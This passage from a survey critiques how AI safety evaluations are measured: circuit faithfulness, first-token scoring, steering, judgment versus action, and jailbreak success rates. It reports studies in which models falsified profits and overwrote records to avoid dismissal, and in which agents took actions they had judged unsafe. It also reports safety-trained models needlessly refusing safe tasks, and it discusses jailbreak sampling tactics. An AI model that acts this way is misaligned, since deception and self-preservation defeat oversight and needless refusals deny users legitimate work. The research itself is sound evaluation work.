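Agreement among the three scores helps a little. Among comparisons in which the two circuits differed on Q, KL alone was wrong 34% of the time, and the three scores were wrong 21% of the time when they all favored the same circuit. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat agreement as stronger evidence, but a 21% error rate is a poor basis for a safety claim. Changing the replacement method is probably a more independent check than changing the scoring formula.

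### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues suspected that replacement causes misranking by putting a circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points on Q and that KL misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the excluded signals to their intact-model values on the same prompt, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged.

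They tried up to 50 subsets of signals per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one subset reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections into a single component, was enough. Resampling was no safer than the other methods, since restoration reversed 49 of the 50 rankings that had gone wrong under it.

The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher even when the circuits stay the same. It is weaker evidence that restoration corrects rankings, because all 100 pairs started out misranked. Any disturbance large enough to change the order counted as a repair, and each pair had many chances to change. The researchers ran no matched random controls. A useful control would restore signals in correctly ranked pairs and count how many become misranked. The researchers caution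 that restored signals may supply information the circuit would not compute by itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new score.

### Is answer agreement the right standard?

Q is also a score, so a misranked pair is strictly a disagreement between two scores. Some evidence suggests that Q measures something real. The ten known circuits scored between 97% and 100% on it, and the published circuit for the name task scored 99%. Swapping out 20% of the name circuit's connections lowered average Q to 66%, and swapping out 75% lowered it to 48%.

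But Q depends only on the top answer. Take the toy model that refuses a request with probability 0.79 and complies with probability 0.11. A circuit that refuses with probability 0.5 and complies with probability 0.4 has the same top answer, so it agrees perfectly with the model under Q, even though it complies almost four times as often. KL reflects that difference, so someone studying dangerous answers would be right to trust it over Q in a case like this.

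Q also depends on the replacement method, because the researchers measured it by resampling. This favors faithfulness under resampling, so some of the rise from 18.0% to 41.2% may come from the mismatch between test conditions rather than from a problem specific to zeros. Q was not always high, either. On Python documentation, the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers, so a "better" circuit for that task could still disagree with the model most of the time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its actual mechanism.

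### Several circuits for one behavior

Faithfulness would be an incomplete guide even if it ranked circuits perfectly, because several circuits can share the top score. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name task with all other connections set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for overlapping with earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realizations rather than *the* mechanism.

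Each circuit could do the task alone, but removing either one and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. This happened even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. A circuit's ability to perform a task in isolation therefore doesn't show that the intact model relies on it.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, interpret the same kind of variety differently. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits that copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, from five Pythia models. The words came in five sets that differed in how common they were, and each extraction was run three times. In the largest model, as few as 21% of connections recurred in all three runs, but the circuits performed almost identically on one another's data. In all but the smallest model, the connections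 found for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. These results suggest that the circuits are different samples of one shared computation, and that much of the variation between them is noise from the search.

The two studies are compatible because Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differed from each other, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and looked for what stayed the same across runs. They also used different replacement methods. Under zero replacement, the performance of the copying circuits in the three largest Pythia models fell to near chance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an even sharper conflict between zero replacement and resampling, which "disagree completely about the same neurons". It also finds that alternative circuits are more common when a model is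 unsure of its answer.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers enforce its boundary. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the measured accuracy of the connections common to all five sets of words by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only those connections, so most of the apparent success came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

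Circuits also vary between models that behave alike. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of attention heads that can carry an answer from one prompt to another in more than 90% of cases. On the name task, GPT-2 small needed three heads and five models with the same architecture needed two, although all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. For recalling capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while models from the same family with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

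A difference of one head may matter less than it seems, because a circuit's size depends on the success rate it is required to reach. If the best pair of heads succeeds 89% of the time in one model and 91% in another, a 90% threshold gives the two circuits different sizes, even though their mechanisms may be nearly the same. With a 95% threshold, one model's circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training. Still, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal circuits, so a team can't assume that a circuit found in one model will match the one in the next.

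### Claiming to have found the mechanism of an unsafe behavior

Suppose a team finds a circuit that reproduces a model's dangerous answers with high faithfulness. This is evidence that the circuit is enough to produce those answers under one replacement method. It doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, or that monitoring it would catch every dangerous answer.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness but also tests what happens when the circuit is removed and whether the circuit is specific to its task. Specificity matters for editing. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found across six tasks and five models that disabling the circuit for one task reduced accuracy on it about as much as disabling the circuit for another. Those circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs and shared most of their components. If a team deleted such a circuit,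 the dangerous answers might disappear only because the deletion had damaged the model in general.

Research on refusal provides an example of a well-supported claim. He et al. tested whether removing a single direction, a particular pattern across a model's activations, would stop the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. In five models that had refused between 65% and 91% of such requests, the refusal rate fell to 1.4% or less. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The models' refusal rates alone did not show that refusal depended on a single direction. The claim covers only the effect of one specified change, but a developer needs to know that effect to judge how fragile the safeguard is.

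Such claims need only one successful example. He and colleagues audited 223 of them about small sets of heads and established 220, using a statistical test designed for searches over many candidates, with an error rate of at most 5% for each claim. Picking the best-scoring set is riskier, because with many candidates some will look good by luck. With 100 prompts, that shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts the error rate was still 16%.

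To show that a circuit is a model's only route to an unsafe behavior, a team would have to rule out every alternative. A study by He and colleagues did this for small sets of heads on harmless tasks. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly as the sets get larger. For most unsafe behaviors, a team can realistically show that a circuit contributes and that removing it helps on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only source of the behavior.

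## Do answer probabilities predict what a model writes and does?

Most of the scores in the circuit studies come from a single token. Users read whole responses, and a model that works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools, also takes actions. A researcher can read the probabilities of the first token after one pass through the model. Written answers take many passes and then a judge to classify them, and actions require a simulated workplace with tools, records and a task. Testers therefore often use a score that is easy to obtain as evidence about behavior that would take much more work to observe.

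### First tokens and written answers

MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has four-option questions on 57 subjects. To score it cheaply, a tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the response and counts the highest as the model's answer. How well this predicts the written answer depends on how much probability the four letters have between them. Call that total m. The remaining responses, with probability 1 − m, begin with some other word, such as "Sure", and reach an answer later. If the model always sticks to a letter it has started with, then for each option k

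P(letter k) ≤ P(answer k) ≤ P(letter k) + (1 − m)

The upper limit applies when every response that starts with another word ends in answer k. So if the most probable letter leads the second by more than 1 − m, it must also be the most probable written answer. If m is small, we can infer very little from the letter probabilities. Suppose A has probability 0.03, B has 0.02 and "Sure" has 0.95, and nine in ten responses that begin with "Sure" end in B, while the rest end in A. The first-token method gives A, but the model writes B 87.5% of the time.

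Many chat models of 2023 and 2024 resembled this example. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues, and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. On the survey questions, the first token and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version. When the instructions included a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for about 85% of questions with the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

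Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers failed that subject completely. The answer letters still had probabilities, so a tester who compared them would have scored moral judgments that the model never expressed. On sensitive topics, the first-token method can therefore hide the refusals that a safety tester wants to measure.

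The gap could also make a model look much less capable. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer, when guessing would give 25%. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading that token instead made the results only slightly more stable. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, which usually began with the letter, scored 53.2% by first token and 53.6% by written answer. The two methods disagreed on 56.8% of questions for Gemma and 10.2% for Mistral, as one would expect if m was much higher for Mistral.

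Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 bits for first-token answers and 0.56 for written answers, while Mistral's was 0.52 for both. A statistical correction for the models' preference for certain letters reduced this bias, but Gemma's first-token answers were still more biased than its written ones.

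These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token is then usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", and m is close to zero. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested whether the probability of this opening word is related to getting the answer right. They made models start with their most probable opening word or a less probable one, then let them finish grade-school math problems normally. Gemma4-31B-it assigned a probability of 99.5% to its most probable opening word and about 3 in 10 million to the 20th-ranked one. It solved 96.66% of the problems when it started with the most probable word and 96.63% when it started with the 20th-ranked one.

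Across nine combinations of model and problem set, correctness differed by at most 6.3 percentage points between the 1st and 20th openers. By contrast, the version of Gemma4-31B without instruction tuning had less concentrated opener probabilities, and its correctness fell from 70% with the 1st opener to 55% with the 20th. Kim and No suggest one way that training can concentrate probability on one opener. A common form of reinforcement learning gives every token of a successful response the same credit, so a frequent opener keeps gaining probability from solutions it did little to produce. In their training runs, the top opener's probability rose steadily.

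This result differs from the 2024 one, in which the first token was at least a candidate answer. An opener isn't an answer, so a model's near-certainty about it doesn't indicate confidence in the solution. Kim and No still found that different openers led to noticeably different solutions. In math, many solutions reach the same correct answer, but a response to a dangerous request may depend much more on its first words, because "I can't" and "Sure" commit the model to different responses. The finding for math may therefore not extend to refusals.

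### Steering by multiple choice and in free text

Researchers also use answer probabilities to test steering, a way of changing a model's behavior without retraining it. They record the model's activations on pairs of contrasting answers, such as a flattering reply and a frank one, and average the differences to get a vector. While the model runs, they add this vector to its activations to encourage the behavior, or subtract it to discourage the behavior. To see whether this worked, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gave each model questions with two possible answers and computed

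score = σ( z₊ − z₋ )

where σ is the logistic function, z₊ is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior and z₋ is the logit of the other. Like the refuse-comply logit difference in the toy case, this score leaves out every other response the model might give.

Steering worked reliably by this score. Raj tested seven behaviors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing the settings on one set of questions and keeping them fixed for new ones. The average effect was 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the new questions, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. For three of the behaviors, Raj then gave the models 24 open-ended prompts each. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each response showed the behavior, from 0 to 4, and was not told which model wrote it or how that model had been steered.

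| Behavior | Steered away from it | Not steered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering toward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, increased it, and steering away reduced it. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal didn't increase it. Hallucination increased with steering in either direction. A developer who relied on the two-choice score could apply the vector meant to reduce hallucination and end up with a model that makes up more facts.

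The format of the test seems a better explanation than the change of questions. The same hallucination vectors moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, when the models again chose between only two answers. General damage from steering may also contribute, since a damaged model may make more factual errors in free text whichever direction it was steered. Steering at these strengths lowered accuracy on a small set of math problems by 10 percentage points on average, although the results for most individual settings were too uncertain to show a decline.

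The free-text results are less reliable than the two-choice ones. With so few prompts, the drop from 2.62 to 2.51 for refusal could easily be chance, and Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against people's. Raj also removed 12 of the 288 sets of three responses because a steered Llama 3.1 model never stopped writing, so the averages leave out some of the worst failures. Seven of the 12 came from steering away from refusal and five from steering toward hallucination.

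An earlier comparison found better agreement between the two formats. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared four ways of computing a steering vector in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Averaging the differences gave the best multiple-choice results on all seven behaviors tested. When GPT-4 rated free-text responses from 1 to 10, the same method came first on four behaviors and second on the other three, each time behind a method based on a classifier. Picking a method by its multiple-choice results would therefore have been reasonable, though the chosen method was sometimes much weaker on free text. For corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction or shutdown, the classifier's vector changed the free-text rating by 7.58 points and the averaged one by 2.28.

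Effect sizes carried over from multiple choice to free text less well than the ranking of methods did. With the averaged vector, the probability of the refusing answer was 88% when Im and Li steered toward refusal and 23% when they steered away from it, the widest gap for any of the seven behaviors. In free text, the difference was 0.4 points. The narrowest multiple-choice gap was for "one-box tendency", a preference for one answer to a well-known puzzle in decision theory, but that behavior had the largest free-text difference for the averaged vector, at 2.66 points. The set-up may explain part of this mismatch, because Im and Li tuned the steering strength for multiple choice and used a fixed strength for free text.

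The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Im and Li computed new vectors from written answers before testing free text, so they tested whether a method that works in one format also works in the other. Raj kept the vectors unchanged and tested whether they still worked. A developer who plans to deploy a vector needs the kind of evidence Raj collected, which was unfavorable for refusal and hallucination.

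### Judging an action and taking it

A written answer can still be a poor guide to what an agent does. In *ManagerBench* (2026), Adi Simhi and colleagues showed that models can recognize an option as harmful and choose it anyway when it helps achieve an operational goal. In *SameFact* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a single safety-relevant fact affects a model's judgment of an action, and how much it affects whether the model takes that action.

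Their test consists of 300 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same task, the same earlier observations and the same proposed action, such as sending a data set to an outside recipient. They differ in one fact, for example whether the transfer rules allow delivery to that recipient. The facts fall evenly into four kinds: whether someone authorized the action, whether a rule permits it, what effect it would have, and whether it stays within the agreed scope or consent. Six models met every situation in three formats:

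1. In the judgment format, the model acts as a separate evaluator and replies only ALLOW or BLOCK.
2. In the checkpoint format, the model acts as the agent and must either issue the proposed action or stop.
3. In the open format, the agent may issue the proposed action, take a different one or stop.

Chen and colleagues call the effect of the fact the model's sensitivity:

judgment: P(block, if unsafe) − P(block, if safe)

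checkpoint and open: P(take the action, if safe) − P(take the action, if unsafe)

A model that always responds correctly has a sensitivity of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the fact has 0. The last column below gives the share of unsafe actions each model took in the open format.

| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open | Unsafe actions taken (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0% |
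| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 | 59.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 | 98.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 74.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 | 89.2% |

Every model was less sensitive in the open format than in judgment, but the size of the drop varied widely. GLM ranked third in sensitivity as an evaluator but last as an agent, while Mistral ranked fifth as an evaluator and third as an agent. Someone choosing between the two based on their safety judgments would have picked GLM, which took almost every unsafe action.

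Failure to identify the danger can't explain most of GLM's unsafe actions. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions as an evaluator and took 98.3% of the same actions as an agent. These figures add up to 157.7%, so it must have both blocked and taken at least 57.7% of the actions. For Qwen, which did best in all three formats, the minimum is 32.2%. The models' judgments were also far from perfect, since even Qwen blocked only 74.2% of the unsafe actions.

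The drop also depended on the kind of fact. When a rule prohibited the action, Mistral's sensitivity fell from 86.7 points in judgment to 78.7 in the open format, while GLM's fell from 87.2 to 4.4 and DeepSeek's from 88.3 to 5.8. Facts about an action's effects were harder for most models to carry over into action. Qwen's sensitivity to them fell from 94.7 to 40.0, and Gemma's from 56.8 to 3.1. No single correction factor could convert judgment scores into action scores for all of these cases.

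Chen and colleagues compared how the formats rank the 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of fact. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.817 between judgment and checkpoint and 0.470 between judgment and the open format. Judgment and checkpoint ordered 51 of the 276 pairs of combinations differently (18.5%), while judgment and the open format ordered 90 differently (32.6%). Judgment scores therefore partly predict action, but not well enough to determine which model responds better to which kind of danger.

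Two people checked 120 of the 300 pairs, and both approved 105 of them on every criterion. Most of their doubts were about whether the "unsafe" version was unsafe. Such ambiguity would probably reduce sensitivity, but it is unlikely to explain the differences between formats, because all three used the same pairs.

### Wording and available actions

The open format offers the agent more actions than the checkpoint does. It also omits the checkpoint's statement that the model is only making a decision, that no tool will run and that no further turn will follow. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing all four combinations on the same 300 pairs. The table gives the sensitivity in percentage points.

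| Model | Checkpoint wording, act or stop | Checkpoint wording, open choice | Ordinary wording, act or stop | Ordinary wording, open choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 |

The first and last columns are within 2.6 points of the earlier checkpoint and open results, so random variation between runs does not explain the differences between formats. Averaged over the two sets of actions, the checkpoint wording raised sensitivity in every model, by 8.4 points for MiniMax up to 29.3 for GLM. But it slightly lowered sensitivity for Mistral when the choice was open, and for DeepSeek when the model could only act or stop.

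Letting the agent choose other actions had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Under ordinary wording, it raised Mistral's from 19.9 to 38.2 and lowered DeepSeek's from 42.1 to 9.7. The models chose an alternative in only 111 of the 21,600 responses that allowed one, and DeepSeek never did. In the toy case, a third option mattered because it took probability away from the other two. Alternatives that DeepSeek never chose could not have done this, so the permission itself, or the way the prompt expressed it, must have changed how the model weighed acting against stopping.

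The experiment doesn't show whether adding a checkpoint before every risky action would still help in a real product. In the experiment, the model was told at the checkpoint that nothing would happen, whereas a real product would have to carry out the approved actions. Even at the checkpoint, GLM's sensitivity was only 36 points.

The experiment may also exaggerate how dangerous the models would be in practice. Chen and colleagues told every model in the four-way comparison that it was working in an "inert mock sandbox", meaning a simulation with no real effects, so a model might reasonably treat an unsafe action there as harmless. That could widen the gap between judgment and action, but it can't account for the effect of the checkpoint wording, because all four combinations used the same sandbox instruction. They also recorded only the first response at a point where somebody had already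 proposed the action. An agent left to work for an hour might never reach that point, or might notice the problem later.

### Asking a model how it behaves

Asking a model what it usually does would take even less effort. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, checked such answers against observed behavior. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip for a simulated user, three times each. A judge then labeled every run on 23 traits, including when the agent asks the user questions and what it does if the user's requirements conflict. For 14 of the models, the researchers also turned each trait into a multiple-choice question about the model's typical behavior and asked each question ten times, shuffling the options.

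On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common observed behavior on 50.9% of the 23 traits, compared with the 33.3% expected from random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra matched on the most traits, 16, and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on the fewest, 8, which is about what random answers would achieve.

The models did have stable habits to report. Song and colleagues built one behavioral profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the other half, and a profile's closest match in the other half came from the same model about 90% of the time. The 50.9% may be somewhat too low, because the comparison counts a mismatch even when two behaviors are almost equally common, and the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 84% of the labels they checked. The traits also concern working style, and models' descriptions of their conduct on safety questions might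 be more accurate or less. Still, a developer who relied on these self-reports to predict how an agent handles conflicting requirements could easily be wrong.

### Fixed choices and free action under threat of shutdown

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found similar misconduct with fixed choices and with free action, which could be read as evidence that the format matters less than this. The researchers first had four models manage a simulated company's accounts and told them that continued losses would lead to their dismissal. The instructions didn't offer a choice between honesty and fraud. All four models reported the results correctly in the two profitable years, but each reported false profits in some of the three years with losses. Some models also overwrote the original records.

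The researchers then built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat such as a more efficient competitor. Each scenario offers a safe option that may lead to the system's shutdown and a risky one that keeps it running but harms other people. The model chooses twice, once in a "superficial thought" for users to see and once in an "inner thought" that supposedly stays hidden and guides its real actions.

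The table compares the four models that appear in both parts. The last column averages the published rates over the three years with losses.

| Model | Risky choice, shown to users | Risky choice, hidden | False profits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 9.8% | 64.3% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 8.5% | 53.3% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 73% |

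The hidden choices were closer than the public ones to the overall level of fraud, so a tester could fairly conclude from either part of the study that these models sometimes misbehave to avoid shutdown. But the models ranked differently in the two parts. DeepSeek made the fewest risky hidden choices but reported false profits most often, and GLM made the most risky choices but tied for the lowest rate of fraud. This reversal could be chance, because the study used only five runs per model and a single accounting scenario. Even so, the study does not support using the fixed choices to rank models by how they would act.

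The hidden choice, despite its name, is also something the model writes on request. Across the 20 models tested, the gap between the two choices was widest for GPT-5-Chat, which took the risky option in 0.9% of its public choices and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Qwen3-30B-Thinking took it less often in its hidden choices (1.3%) than in its public ones (25.3%). A prompt that asks for one thought to show and another to conceal may lead some models to invent a character with a secret, which could produce a large gap even in a model that would act safely. GPT-5-Chat was among the safest of the 20 models by its public choices but the most dangerous by its hidden ones. To decide between those conclusions, a tester would have to give it tools, threaten it with shutdown, and record what it did.

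## When does a difference in failure rates mean a difference in safety?

Testers usually summarize a model's behavior as a failure rate, such as an attack success rate. They may then conclude that a model that fails on 40% of requests is safer than one that fails on 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often don't support such conclusions, and they set out two conditions under which a comparison would be sound.

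The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, a condition called conceptual coherence. Each rate must also validly measure its quantity. A large sample can't make up for a lack of coherence. If researchers compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, the difference might be highly significant but would still be no evidence that the new treatment is better.

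Even when both models take the same test, a difference in failure rates may not mean a difference in safety. For example, if a developer has trained the newer model on the test's questions, those questions no longer measure the same thing in both models.

### One try or many

A 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two methods of attacking a Llama 2 chat model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the 31% rate, they generated one response per request. For the method with the 89% rate, they generated 392 responses per request (eight at each of 49 random-sampling settings), picked the one a scoring model rated highest, and had a judge decide whether that response was harmful.

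Write p(x) for the chance that a single response to request x is harmful. The two rates then estimate, roughly,

single-try rate: E[ p(x) ]

any-of-K rate: E[ 1 − (1 − p(x))^K ]

where E is the average over requests and K is the number of independent tries. If p is 0.01, the chance of at least one failure in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98. A model that fails 1% of the time on every request would therefore score 1% on one measure and 98% on the other.

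Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests, but drew 49 responses at every setting to compute both rates. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The any-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random. They conclude that the higher success rates came from combining the random settings with many tries, and that the settings by themselves did not make the model more vulnerable.

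The average can stay the same while the any-of-49 rate rises because the failures spread over more requests. As the temperature went up, many requests became less likely to produce a harmful response, but more of the requests that had almost never produced one now had a small chance of doing so. For any average rate m, the any-of-K rate is lowest, at m, when each request either always or never produces a harmful response, and highest, at 1 − (1 − m)^K, when all requests are equally likely to produce one. With an average of 0.2, the any-of-49 rate could be anywhere from 20% to more than 99.99%.

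The two rates can therefore rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| Model | Single-try rate | Any-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| A: always fails on a fifth of requests, never on the rest | 20% | 20% |
| B: fails 5% of the time on every request | 5% | 92% |

A developer should prefer model B if they are worried about ordinary users, who mostly ask once, and model A if they are worried about a determined person with time to retry.

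An attack method may also owe much of its apparent success to repetition. In a 2024 comparison of 17 methods, Junjie Chu and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. Against the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most succeeded on fewer than 60%. Their 31% baseline for unmodified requests used only one response per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a very random setting, 83% of them succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but 83% is a much fairer baseline for the 17 methods than 31%.

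Readers often can't tell which quantity a paper reports. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works. Others use it for the success rate of the one prompt wording that works best across all requests. If one wording works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

### Requests that aren't dangerous

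Even when the quantities are comparable, a failure rate is only as valid as the requests used to measure it. Chu and colleagues intended each of their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers these has not violated any reasonable policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden but don't give it enough detail to do it. The success rates above 80% that Chu and colleagues had reported in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore poor evidence that the models broke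 the policy.

If a model fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about crime, the adult-content requests may just be easier to fail. If both sets were samples of what real users ask, the difference in failure rates would describe how the model behaves in use.

### How judge errors create a difference

Suppose a model's true failure rate is α. The judge flags a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of the harmful responses and a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of the harmless ones. Since harmful responses make up a share α of the total and harmless ones 1 − α, the judge is expected to report

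measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on models A and B, the measured difference in failure rates is the true difference multiplied by the judge's TPR minus its FPR, or (TPR − FPR) · (α_A − α_B). The errors shrink the difference but cannot reverse it, as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. The errors distort ratios more. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, true rates of 10% and 1% become measured rates of 13.5% and 5.9%, so a tenfold difference appears to be only slightly more than twofold.

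If a judge's errors vary between models, their measured failure rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half of the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. These rates imply that the judge flags 90% of the harmful and 30% of the harmless responses from the first system, but 76% and 16% of those from the second. It is too strict with the first system and too lenient with the second, which its overall accuracy does not show.

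Something similar happens with real models. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a typical safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In their results, changing the judge also reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats such shifts as a validity problem, since the score can change while the responses stay the same.

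False positives do much more damage when a request counts as failed if any of many tries is flagged. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 tries at each. Real judges probably repeat their errors on similar responses, which would lower that figure, but this way of counting still requires a judge with very few false positives.

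### Refusing and acting safely

A judge that detects refusals perfectly may still not measure safety. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *AURA-Eval*. They truncated records of agents' work at a risky point and had 20 models produce the next action, in 1,249 cases altogether. A panel of three models then labeled each action by type (such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation, proposing an alternative or refusing) and by whether it avoided the risk.

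Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but differed in how often they acted safely. The refusal rate didn't reflect this difference, which came from what the models did when they didn't refuse. Refusals were always safe in this test, but proposing an alternative was generally safe too. Models trained specifically for safety refused more often than other open-weight models, even when they could have completed the task safely. A tester who equates refusal with safety would count those needless refusals in the safety-trained models' favor.

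The failure rate also depended heavily on whether the task could be completed safely. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when it could and in 26.8% to 40.0% when it couldn't. A model that fails in 6% of cases with a safe solution and 30% of cases without one would have an overall failure rate of 11% on a test where a fifth of the cases have no safe solution, and 25% on a test where four fifths have none. Such totals can't be meaningfully compared across tests without knowing the mix of cases.

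### Harm in the answer or in the reasoning

A reasoning model may discuss how to do something dangerous and then refuse to help. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used three definitions of an unsafe response:

- Ans counts harmful help in the final answer.
- Any counts it in the answer or the visible reasoning, which the judge reads separately.
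- Full counts it anywhere in the response, which the judge reads in one piece.

The experiment used about 1,640 harmful requests to test Qwen3 models, whose reasoning ("thinking") users can switch on and off without changing the weights. The last two columns compare the two modes on the same requests, in percentage points. The change by Ans includes only requests with an answer in both modes, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the rates.

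| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Unsafe reasoning, thinking on | Change by Ans | Change by Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% | +9.2 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% | +1.7 | +5.2 |

For the largest model, a developer could report either no clear loss of safety or a definite one, depending on the definition chosen. The 1.7-point increase in unsafe answers narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.0535), while the 5.2-point increase under Any easily meets it (p below one in 10 million).

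Part of this gap comes from how failure is defined. With thinking off, the model writes no reasoning for the judge to flag, so judging the reasoning as well as the answer can only add failures when thinking is on. Whether those failures should count depends on who can read the reasoning. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, but many commercial services hide it.

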